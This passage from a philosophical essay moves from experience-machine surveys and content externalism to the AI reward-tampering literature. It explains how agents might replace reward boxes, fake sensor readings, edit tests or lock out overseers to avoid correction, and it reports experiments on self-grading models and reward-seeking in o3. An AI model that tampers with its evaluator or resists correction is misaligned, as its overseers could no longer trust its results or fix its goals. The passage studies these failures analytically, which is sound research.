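Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes Nozick's own question, which De Brigard had not asked his students. Of the 79 students, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. The gap between this and De Brigard's results is large, though Weijers warns that differences between the groups of students may explain some of it.

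Status quo bias would explain why people who start outside the machine tend to stay outside while many who start inside stay in. It would not explain why about half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they had known for one they had heard nothing about. The students who chose Monaco may have wanted the money, but neither comfort nor familiarity can explain why 3 of the 24 students chose a prison. Three students are too few to refute hedonism, and one or two of them may not have been serious. But if even one was sincere and wanted to live in the real world, that supports the claim about desire.

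In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that people may also refuse the machine because they are averse to risk. He also points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. This is weaker evidence than the reversed cases, because people in Second Life know where they are and mostly meet other people there, unlike the artist whose friends laugh at him behind his back.

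### Removing the bias

A reversed scenario does not remove status quo bias. As Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, observes, it makes the bias favour the machine. Weijers tried to construct a case in which it favoured neither side. He changed Nozick's scenario in stages and gave each version to a different group of students:

| Scenario | What changed | Chose the machine |
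|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | | 16% |
| You have tried the machine and may now enter permanently | Fewer worries about whether it works and who depends on you | About 32% |
| A stranger may enter permanently | The choice is for someone else | About 44% |
| A stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | Neither option is the status quo | 55% |

The stranger in the last version, Boris, has just learned that someone has been switching him between reality and an experience machine without his noticing. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing.

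The final step removes the status quo and accounts for about 12 of the 40 points by which the first and last versions differ. An earlier run of the same comparison also gave a gap of 12 points, with 75 of 124 students sending Boris to the machine and 45 of 93 sending the stranger who had never lived in one. Choosing for someone else may also weaken the bias, so its total effect could be greater than 12 points. But the biggest change, of 16 points, came from clearing up worries that had nothing to do with the value of reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in similar ways, compared with 39 percent of laypeople.

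Rowland objects that Weijers's final version offers Boris a far more pleasant life in the machine. Someone could think that reality is good in itself but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed, despite the instructions, that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

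This result has a weakness that Weijers and Nicholls call the "freebie problem". If two lives are equally pleasant and only one is real, even someone fairly confident in hedonism should choose the real one, in case hedonism is wrong. Rowland's survey also didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said something about reality mattering in itself. So the freebie problem probably doesn't explain most of the answers, but the survey can't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

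De Brigard asked people what they would want for themselves, whereas Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris. The answers about Boris are evidence of what people believe about welfare, but only indirect evidence of what they desire. A person could consistently send Boris to the machine for his own good and refuse to enter it herself.

### Families and pills

Smith thought instead that people stay where they are because leaving would mean losing particular people and places they love. If so, their reluctance is not irrational. Weijers tested this with two online surveys in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). In both, respondents could permanently enter a personal machine and enjoy a much better life among "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, none of whom would be real. Of 140 people, 42 percent thought they should accept for their own sake. Another 101 people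 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact for good. In this second group, 68 percent thought they should accept.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) concludes from this that reality matters less to people than their relationships do. But a preference for staying with one's actual family is a preference about the world, so part of what looked like a preference for reality in general may be attachment to a few real people. The surveys do not quite establish this either, because losing one's family also makes life outside lonelier, which would give someone who cared only about her experiences the same reason to change her answer.

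Weijers also tested whether personal traits correlated with answers to the first survey. People who were interested in virtual reality, disliked ambiguity and disagreement, or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. The link with depression is consistent with the idea that someone can care about reality and still give it up when life outside is bad enough.

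Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produced pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent of their respondents would enter the machine, but 53 percent would take the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the difference. It also leaves the person's perception of the world intact. Someone who takes it still sees her real children, and may enjoy their company more. Her beliefs about her circumstances can all be true, even if her feelings don't suit them. The higher figure for the pill is therefore compatible with people caring a great deal about reality.

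In a 2021 study, K. Inglis instead removed the simulated world. She asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure, like the high from heroin, and no other experience. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about. This is a reason to doubt that people value pleasure alone, but it doesn't isolate a preference about the world, because the machine also deprives everyone of interesting experiences.

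### The hedonist's explanation

In 2000, Matthew Silverstein offered hedonists a reply that does not depend on surveys. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that pleasure shapes all of our desires. People come to want real friends and real achievements because these have generally brought them pleasure, while delusions have generally ended badly. That desire is strong enough to make them refuse the machine even though, in this case, reality would be less pleasant. A hedonist can therefore explain the refusal without supposing that reality is good in itself.

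The encyclopedia answers that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that people are motivated only by pleasure. It says the experience machine is a counterexample to that theory, because most people choose the less pleasant option. This reply works against the view that people always choose what they expect to be most pleasant. It works less well against Silverstein, whose claim is about where desires come from, because a desire that formed because it led to pleasure can persist when it no longer does.

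A better answer is that the origin of a desire does not determine what the desire is about. A boy may start to care about his dog because playing with it is fun. Years later, when the dog is old and ill, he wants it to be comfortable, and he would not accept a pill that made him believe it was. Pleasure helped to produce his desire, but only the dog's comfort can satisfy it. Silverstein's story, if true, weakens step 5 of the argument, because it gives another explanation of why reality matters to people for its own sake. But it does not weaken the claim about desire. The story relies on that claim, because it is meant to explain how creatures trained by pleasure came to want something other than pleasure.

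### Twin Earth and the brain in a vat

Nozick set aside the questions of whether you can know that you are not already plugged into his machine and whether the machine's experiences "themselves constitute a real world". It seems safe to ignore these questions for a person who enters as an adult. They become important for a person who has lived in a simulation since birth, because it is not obvious what her desires are about.

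Hilary Putnam's paper *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) contains the best-known version of the thought experiment on which most of this discussion draws. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. It is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ, and without chemistry nobody could tell the two apart. In 1750, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both use the word "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each of them and his community have been drinking and talking about. Nothing inside their heads makes the difference. (Real human bodies are full of water, so the two could not be perfect duplicates, but the argument does not depend on that detail.)

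Other philosophers, particularly Tyler Burge, extended the point from words to thoughts. According to content externalism, what a person's beliefs and desires are about depends partly on her surroundings and her history with them.

Suppose Oscar and his double each want a glass of water, and a visitor hands each of them a glass of XYZ. Oscar's double has what he wants, but on this view Oscar does not, even though the drink tastes right and he will never complain. So different things can satisfy the desires of two people who are alike on the inside. If Oscar had wanted only a certain taste, either liquid would have satisfied his desire.

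In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied the idea to an old sceptical worry. *The Neurotic Dogma of Reality* (Blog of the APA, 2023) sets out the worry as an argument. If you can know that you have hands, you can know that you are not a handless brain in a vat. But your evidence seems to support having hands no better than it supports being such a brain, so it seems you cannot know even that you have hands.

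Putnam imagines that all thinking creatures have always been brains in a vat, and that automatic machinery tends them and supplies their experiences. When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree", its thought has no connection to a real tree. Putnam compares this to an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had any contact with him. The brain's word "tree" must refer to something that does affect the brain, such as the part of the program that produces its tree experiences. Its words "brain" and "vat" work in the same way. So its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false, because the brain is not one of the things its words "brain in a vat" refer to.

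Many philosophers doubt that this argument defeats the sceptic. The sceptic can reply that the brain is still in a bad position and merely lacks the words to describe it. The argument also doesn't apply to someone whose brain a surgeon put in a vat last night. She learned the word "tree" from real trees, so when she thinks she sees a tree this morning, she is wrong.

### Chalmers on lifelong simulations

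David Chalmers goes further than Putnam. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), and at greater length in *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a person who has always lived in a simulation is mostly right about her world. His argument compares her situation with a surprising discovery about physics:

1. Suppose physicists found that particles are not fundamental, and that a process of computation underlies them. This would tell people what tables are ultimately made of. It would not show that there are no tables.
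2. Suppose also that someone outside space and time set this computation going, and that human minds exist outside physical space and interact with it, roughly as Descartes thought. There would still be tables.
3. A lifelong inhabitant of a simulation is in just this situation. Programmers created her world, computation underlies everything in it, and her brain is outside it, receiving signals from it and sending signals back.
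4. So there are tables in her world, and most of her everyday beliefs are true.

Nell, an inhabitant of a lifelong simulation, uses the word "table" to refer to a pattern in the computer. That pattern causes her to see a table, supports the patterns she calls plates, and blocks the pattern she calls her knee. When she wants a table that seats six and the shop delivers one, her desire is satisfied.

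The weakest point is probably step 3, which assumes that anything that plays a table's role in relation to other things is a table. One might object that a table must take up space, while the data that make up Nell's table may be scattered over a dozen memory chips. Chalmers replies that what she calls "space" is whatever plays the role of space in her world, and that people already accept odd accounts of solid objects from physics. This reply is persuasive if people understand space only through what it does. Someone who thinks they also grasp what space is like in itself will conclude that Nell has only a very reliable illusion of a table.

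Whether a sim​ulated person's desires are satisfied also depends on how the simulation works. Suppose Nell goes away for a month and wants her garden to do well in the meantime. If the computer keeps track of the soil and the rain, there is a fact about how the garden is doing, which can satisfy or frustrate her desire. If the computer stops simulating the garden when she leaves and makes up a plausible one when she returns, nothing grew while she was away. The flowers look the same to her in either case. So even inside a simulation, a preference about the garden differs from a preference about how it looks, and a moisture gauge there could stick and give Nell a wrong reading.

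### Friends with minds, and not being deceived

Nell also wants her friend Tom to have a mind, and she would be horrified to learn that he didn't. Tom might be another person whose brain is attached to the same computer, in which case her desire is satisfied. Nozick considered a shared tank like this, in which everyone has a matching piece of the same illusion, and thought it less objectionable than a solitary one. Or Tom might be a simulated person with a detailed simulated brain. Chalmers thinks such a person could be conscious, though other philosophers deny it, and whether Nell has what she wants depends on who is right. Finally, Tom might be a puppet, a simple program that produces friendly remarks and has no experiences.

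Externalism does not help Nell if Tom is a puppet. One might suggest that her word "mind" refers to whatever produces friendly behaviour in her world, just as "table" refers to whatever produces table experiences. But Nell has a mind herself, and she wants Tom to have experiences too. Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if two people who are alike inside could use it to refer to different things because their surroundings differ. "Water" is such a word, but "conscious" seems not to be. A strict externalist might disagree and say that children learn to talk about minds by watching other people behave. Even so, Nell doesn't need a word for minds to express her wish. She can hope that Tom is like her in the respect she cares about, and a puppet is not like her in that respect.

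Her desire not to be deceived is harder to assess, because it could be any of several desires. If she wants her everyday beliefs to be true, on Chalmers's view they mostly are. If she wants nobody to keep an important truth from her on purpose, the answer depends on who, if anyone, runs the simulation. In Putnam's version the machinery exists by chance, so nobody is deceiving her. Programmers who had planted false evidence that her world was not a simulation would be deceiving her, even if most of her everyday beliefs were true. If she wants to know the ultimate nature of things, her desire is unsatisfied, but physicists outside the simulation may not know it either.

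Chalmers's argument also doesn't show that Nell achieves what she seems to achieve. Nozick's machine follows a program the customer chose in advance. If Nell's simulation responds to her choices, she can really write a novel there, and other inhabitants can read it. If the program instead gives her every sentence along with the feeling of having thought of it, the novel exists but she did not write it.

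### Moving in and being born there

Suppose a novelist enters an experience machine at forty, and her husband Daniel stays outside. From then on her experiences are exactly like those of Nell, who grew up in a simulation and is married to a man there also called Daniel. Each woman wants her Daniel to be faithful and believes that he is.

The novelist's desire is about the man she married before she entered the machine, so nothing that happens inside it can satisfy or frustrate that desire. If he is faithful to her memory, her desire is satisfied, even if the machine shows her a Daniel who is having an affair. Her desire for his company is unsatisfied every evening, though she seems to be having dinner with him. Nell's desire is about the Daniel in the simulation, the only one she has ever known. If he has a mind and is faithful to her, she has what she wants. If he is a puppet, she doesn't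 have a husband in the sense she cares about, and the novelist's real husband would be no substitute.

The difference between them may shrink with time. Philosophers who discuss "slow switching" suppose that someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing, and many think that after enough years his word "water" comes to refer to the liquid there. After thirty years in the machine, the novelist's word "table" may similarly refer to the machine's tables. Her word "Daniel" is less likely to come to refer to an imitation, because she still means the man she met at twenty-five. If the name did shift, she would have a new desire about someone else, and her old wish to be with her husband would have disappeared without coming true.

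De Brigard asked his students to imagine that, like Nell, they had spent their whole lives in a machine. Those who chose to stay may have been indifferent to reality or afraid of change. But if Chalmers is right and the people around them in the machine had minds, a student who stayed for her mother's sake would have been staying with her actual mother. Anyone she met outside would have been a stranger, even if a technician had given that person her mother's face.

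## Utility from a reward signal and utility from a history

Suppose the owner of the water tank attaches a box to it. Each evening the box reads the gauge and sends the agent a 1 if the needle points to full and a 0 if it doesn't. The owner hopes that an agent built to collect these numbers will keep the tank full. But the agent has a screwdriver and could replace the box with one that sends 1 every evening. Whether it would gain from the replacement depends on how its calculations account for the box.

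### Two ways to connect a reward device

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, contrasts agents that maximise reward with what he calls observation-utility agents. A reward maximiser chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

Σₕ Pr(h | past, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ).

Here h stands for a complete history, Pr(h | past, a) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it now does a, and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that arrive in the course of it. An observation-utility agent chooses the action that gives the highest value of

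Σₕ Pr(h | past, a) × U(h),

where U is the utility function the agent has now. Since rewards are part of the history, U could simply add them up, and then the agents would be the same. Dewey in fact proved that any agent fits the formula with U. The formula makes a difference only if U scores something other than the reward, such as the gauge readings.

Suppose U assigns 1 to any history in which the gauge reads full in the evening and 0 to any other. As before, repairing the pump fills the tank with probability 0.8, so both agents value the repair at 0.8. They also agree that if they replace the box instead, the tank will stay empty, the gauge will read empty, and the new box will send a 1.

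The reward maximiser finds a reward of 1 in this predicted history and replaces the box. The observation-utility agent applies U to the same history. Because the gauge reads empty there, U gives 0, and the agent repairs the pump. It knows that the new box would send a 1, but it doesn't use that signal to calculate utility.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compares this in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is on the Seine" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions the word. The reward maximiser's goal mentions a function, because it wants a high output from whatever function is in the box. The observation-utility agent uses the function to judge possible futures. Similarly, a man whose only aim is to follow the note on his fridge can make that easier by rewriting the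 note. If he has read the note and now wants to buy milk, rewriting it won't help him.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square is a decision, a diamond is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and a circle is any other variable. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

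An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and the result would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the thing in question, to a diamond. The agent may lack the goal even when such a path exists, because an arrow shows that an effect is possible but not how large it is or in which direction it goes.

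In the tank example, the agent's action can affect the reward through the water or through the box. The owner wants the agent to increase its reward only through the water. Because the agent can also act on the box, an ordinary reward maximiser may have an incentive for evaluator tampering, which is changing the function or device that produces the reward. It would have no such incentive if, for example, the box already sent the highest possible reward whatever happened.

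The remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 proposed that agents able to rewrite their own code should judge simulated futures with the reward function they have now. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. An ordinary agent making a decision at time k maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

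so it can gain by changing later settings. An agent that evaluates with its current function maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The agent cannot change the settings at time k because they are already in place when it acts. This removes the direct path from the action through the future box to the reward. The function here scores world states, while Dewey's scores histories, but the remedy works the same way.

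### An agent whose goals will change

The remedy creates a new problem, called time-inconsistency. The agent always pursues its current function, so it may undo its own work if that function changes. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after its function changes, pushes them out again to make room for diamonds.

An agent that foresees such changes has a reason to prevent them. The diagram still contains an indirect path in which the agent's present action affects its future function, that function affects its future actions, and those actions affect states that its present function scores. Suppose the tank develops a crack, and the owner plans to reset the box tomorrow so that it rewards a half-full tank. An agent that wants a full tank, and knows the reset will make it want a half-full one, may lock the owner out tonight.

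Everitt and colleagues show that under three assumptions, preserving the function is the only reason such an agent can have to influence it:

- The function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The function carries no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
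- The function scores states of the world and does not score its own future settings.

A designer can instead build an agent that ignores the coming change. It plans each action as if it would keep its present function and control all its later actions itself. Such an agent has no incentive to protect or alter the function if the function is private and scores only states. It would let the owner reset the box, but it would also let a vandal do so.

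In the example that Everitt and colleagues use to compare these designs, an agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. The best policy for each kind of agent is as follows:

| Kind of agent | What it does about its function | What it collects |
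|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Changes the settings to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Passes the user and gets corrected | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes evaluates them with its current function, so it does not tamper to get easy reward. But it also keeps that function when its designer wants to correct it, and any errors in the function carry over into its evaluations.

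The last row of the table is close to Dewey's own proposal, which he calls a value learner. This agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one, and it treats its history as evidence. It maximises

Σₕ Pr(h | past, a) × Σ_U Pr(U | h) × U(h).

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's proposal, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to each, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out the location first reduces utility by 0.1. A value learner scores each future with the probabilities it would have in that future, so finding out first has an expected utility of 0.9, and the drone chooses to do so. If it instead scored its plans with its present mixture of the two utility functions, one for each destination, delivering to either place would be worth 0.5,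 and finding out first would lower that to 0.4.

If such an agent's probabilities are coherent, it cannot expect to raise the probability of a utility function that is easy to satisfy by choosing what to observe. But the post warns that the danger returns when the evidence comes from people the agent can influence. It suggests asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. One way to make the answer no is to have the agent predict updates to its utility function using a model in which its actions cannot affect them. The model would be false, but the agent would no longer expect to gain by manipulating people.

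Everitt and colleagues find a milder problem even when everything works as intended. An agent trying to learn what its user wants might force the user to answer questions.

### A practical version

These results are about ideal agents. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a practical agent that treats each new experience as a possible change to its values. When the agent receives a reward that its reward model did not predict, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how much each copy would achieve, using its current model of reward and value. It learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

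If these estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the policy that results from accepting an experience is at most 2ε worse than the alternative. The worst case occurs when the agent overrates the copy that learned from the experience by ε and underrates the other copy by ε.

The researchers tried the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, a switch changed the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the true score still counted rocks as bad. In a task with a robot arm, pressing a hidden button gave a one-off bonus of 50. Ordinary learning agents exploited these flaws, while the modified agents avoided them and ended up performing about as well as agents trained on the true score.

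The method needs some initial experience that is free of exploits. If that experience had included the switch, the agent might have valued the switch from the start. In another of the grid worlds, the agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. Judging by current values was enough to protect the agent from a misleading reward, but for this task Opryshko and colleagues also gave it a model of the environment that left out the illusion and accurately predicted what would happen to the tomatoes.

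### Faked observations

A reader raised the same problem in the comments on Demski's post, asking whether an observation-utility agent is also safe from faked observations, and Demski granted that it isn't. Such an agent will still wedge the tank's needle if it scores gauge readings, as the gauge-scoring agent did before there was a box.

With the box added, the expected utilities are:

| What the agent scores | Repair the pump | Replace the box | Wedge the needle |
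|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards it receives | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| The gauge readings, by its current function | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| The water in the tank | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by its current utility function stops the gauge-scoring agent from tampering with the box, but not from wedging the needle. Wedging the needle is sensor tampering, which changes the information that reaches the evaluator but not the evaluator itself.

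### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

Everything so far assumes that an agent is trying to maximise a quantity its designer wrote down. In most modern systems, a training process instead adjusts a neural network so that behaviour that led to high reward becomes more likely. The resulting network does not necessarily contain the reward function or aim at high reward.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made this objection in 2022 and defends it in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025). On his view, reward shapes the agent, and what the agent ends up wanting is a separate question. If a network earns reward for repairing pumps, training strengthens whatever computations led it to repair them. These may concern leaks, valves and water levels, and have nothing to do with the box. Similarly, the boy who came to care about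 his dog because playing with it was fun did not end up caring only about fun.

Turner distinguishes pursuing reward for its own sake from finding an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. He thinks nearly all the "reward hacking" in recent models is the second kind. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

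However, Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had argued that reward could not become an agent's main goal because a network would have no concept of reward early in training, when its goals take shape. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner therefore thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously as a model's main goal.

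Demski replies that feedback cannot penalise a model for predicting how the feedback process will judge each answer and giving the answer that will score best. Such a model does as well as one that does what its designers want when the feedback is right, and better when the feedback is wrong. Correcting particular errors in the feedback only changes what the model predicts.

Demski's point is that training would not remove a model that seeks reward. This does not refute Turner, because it doesn't show that training would produce such a model. A network might learn to care about pumps long before it learned to predict its graders, and if the feedback was accurate, training would then do little to change it. But Demski's point does mean that good behaviour in training is poor evidence that a model doesn't seek reward.

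### Evidence from trained models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models grade their own work. They first proved that an ideal agent does best by manipulating the measurement at every step if manipulation always yields the maximum reward of 1, honest work yields at most some r below 1, and a reward received one step later counts for γ times as much. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less.

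In the experiment, some models received their own grade as the reward, while others graded themselves but were rewarded for the true quality of their answers. On a task of summarising news stories, a Llama model whose grades set its reward soon gave itself about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. A model with an external reward and no self-grading reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Models whose grades had no effect on their reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, much less than the 0.92 for models that set their own reward.

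Training therefore moved these models towards manipulation when manipulation increased their reward. Turner could accept this, because a model can learn to write high grades without any concept of reward. Training would strengthen that habit as it would any other rewarded behavior.

To test a model's motives, researchers have to change what it believes about its reward and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. Another copy's documents described a grader that rewarded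 honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, and never showed a model acting on either.

The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
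|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests on harmless coding style choices, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. In conflicts between two of these other parties, the models' preferences changed much less during training.

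This is good evidence that training with reward can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes will earn reward. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But when Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it identified the right party in most cases. They also report supporting evidence from inside other models. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

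None of this refutes Turner's claim that reward is not by definition what a trained agent wants. His prediction that reward will not become the main goal is harder to assess, because the o3 study counts a model as seeking reward whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. One commenter on Turner's essay thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. But the commenter thinks o3 would not short-circuit its own reward if it could.

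Following a grader's preferences is also different from wanting to replace the grader. A pupil who writes to please her teacher will cut her adverbs when she hears that he hates them, but she may not want to replace him with a teacher who gives everyone top marks. The experiment with o3 changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences, and a pupil would respond to that kind of change whether or not she wanted a different teacher.

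Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks that come closer to replacing the grader. Both learned to edit the files containing the tests that decided their reward. When Højmark and colleagues gave them the invented documents, they followed the grader more than the original models did. On one choice of coding style, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But because training had rewarded the edits, the models could have learned to make them without wanting reward as such.

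It can also be unclear what counts as the evaluator. Another commenter on Turner's essay describes an AI that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. This looks like tampering with the reward function, but a third commenter would class the timer as an input to that function, like a camera. If that is right, the AI tampered with an input, as in wedging the needle, and judging the plan by its current reward function would not have stopped it.

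## The delusion box and sensor tampering

Wedging a needle fakes the reading on one instrument, but an agent might be able to rewrite all of its sensor readings. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would use this ability. Their agents are idealised variants of AIXI with no limits on computing power, so if one of them uses it, bad reasoning is not the cause.

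### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action aₜ and a program dₜ.
2. The inner environment responds to aₜ with an observation eₜ.
3. The box runs the program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the result, oₜ = dₜ(eₜ).

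At first, the box passes observations on unchanged. A tank agent could send it a program that replaces every gauge reading with "full", or one that adds 20 litres to each reading. The inner environment has no access to the program. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that a box exists as their arguments require.

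### Four agents

All four agents maximise expected utility, but they differ in what they score and in which future steps they count:

| Agent | Utility at a step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations show that the goal has just been reached, otherwise 0 | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
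| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

An agent with the last utility function starts with a huge number of hypotheses about its environment, each a computer program with a prior probability. It discards any program whose output doesn't match what it observes. The prior probability of a history is the sum of the prior probabilities of the programs that still fit it, so this agent's utility rises as it rules out more programs.

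### When a reward-seeking agent uses the box

Suppose an agent assigns probability P to there being a delusion box. If there is one, the agent can use it to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Trying to use the box therefore has an expected average reward of at least P per step, even if the attempt would earn nothing without a box.

If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets r if there is one and at most 1 if there isn't. Not using it is therefore worth at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box must be better once

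P > P × r + 1 − P, which means P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the delusion box will use it once P exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

These thresholds are higher than they need to be, since the derivation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If honest work instead earns r whether or not there is a box, and trying to use a missing box earns nothing, then using the box is worth P and honest work is worth r, so the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9. If a failed attempt loses no reward, any probability above zero is enough. Africa and Ting assume that the manipulating action is always available, so their proof that manipulation beats honest work covers the case where P is 1.

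The reward-seeking agent's observations contain a reward and other information. Its program can change the reward and leave the rest alone, so the agent doesn't have to blind itself. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but point out that this agent can still reason and learn about the world.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent needs a sequence of observations that counts as success. Suppose the box can produce one in s steps, while reaching the goal honestly takes n steps. Since each step of delay halves the value, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻ˢ and honest work at most 2⁻ⁿ. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2ˢ⁻ⁿ. If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1 percent. The agent may gamble on the box even when it is certain that it could succeed honestly, because it values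 earlier success more.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on a theorem about how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes before it has learned its environment. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the predictor makes about 20 mistakes if its environment has a prior probability of one in a million, and more if the environment is more complex. But the agent only needs to learn that there is a box, not how its whole environment works. Many possible environments contain a box, so this has a higher prior probability. The agent can then program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another mistake.

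The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from observations it has written itself, because they cannot help it decide between hypotheses about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent might try the box but will not use it consistently. Their argument concerns an ideal version that already knows how its environment will respond, but they expect a learning version to end up behaving the same way.

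However, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), this result depends on the box's programs being unable to produce random observations. If the box could toss coins, every long sequence of tosses would be very improbable, so an agent that seeks improbable histories would have a reason to use it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations of such agents, shows the same weakness without a box. Two agents that valued improbable observations started next to a tile that emitted random ones, and they stopped exploring and watched it incessantly. A third agent, which valued changes in its beliefs about which environment it was in, explored normally because the noise did not change those beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likewise distinguishes agents that seek entropy, and are distracted by noise, from agents that seek information.

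The better kind of knowledge-seeking agent would resist even a delusion box that tossed coins. But it would be a poor choice for looking after a water tank, because it would fill the tank only if it would learn something by doing so.

### How much the arguments establish

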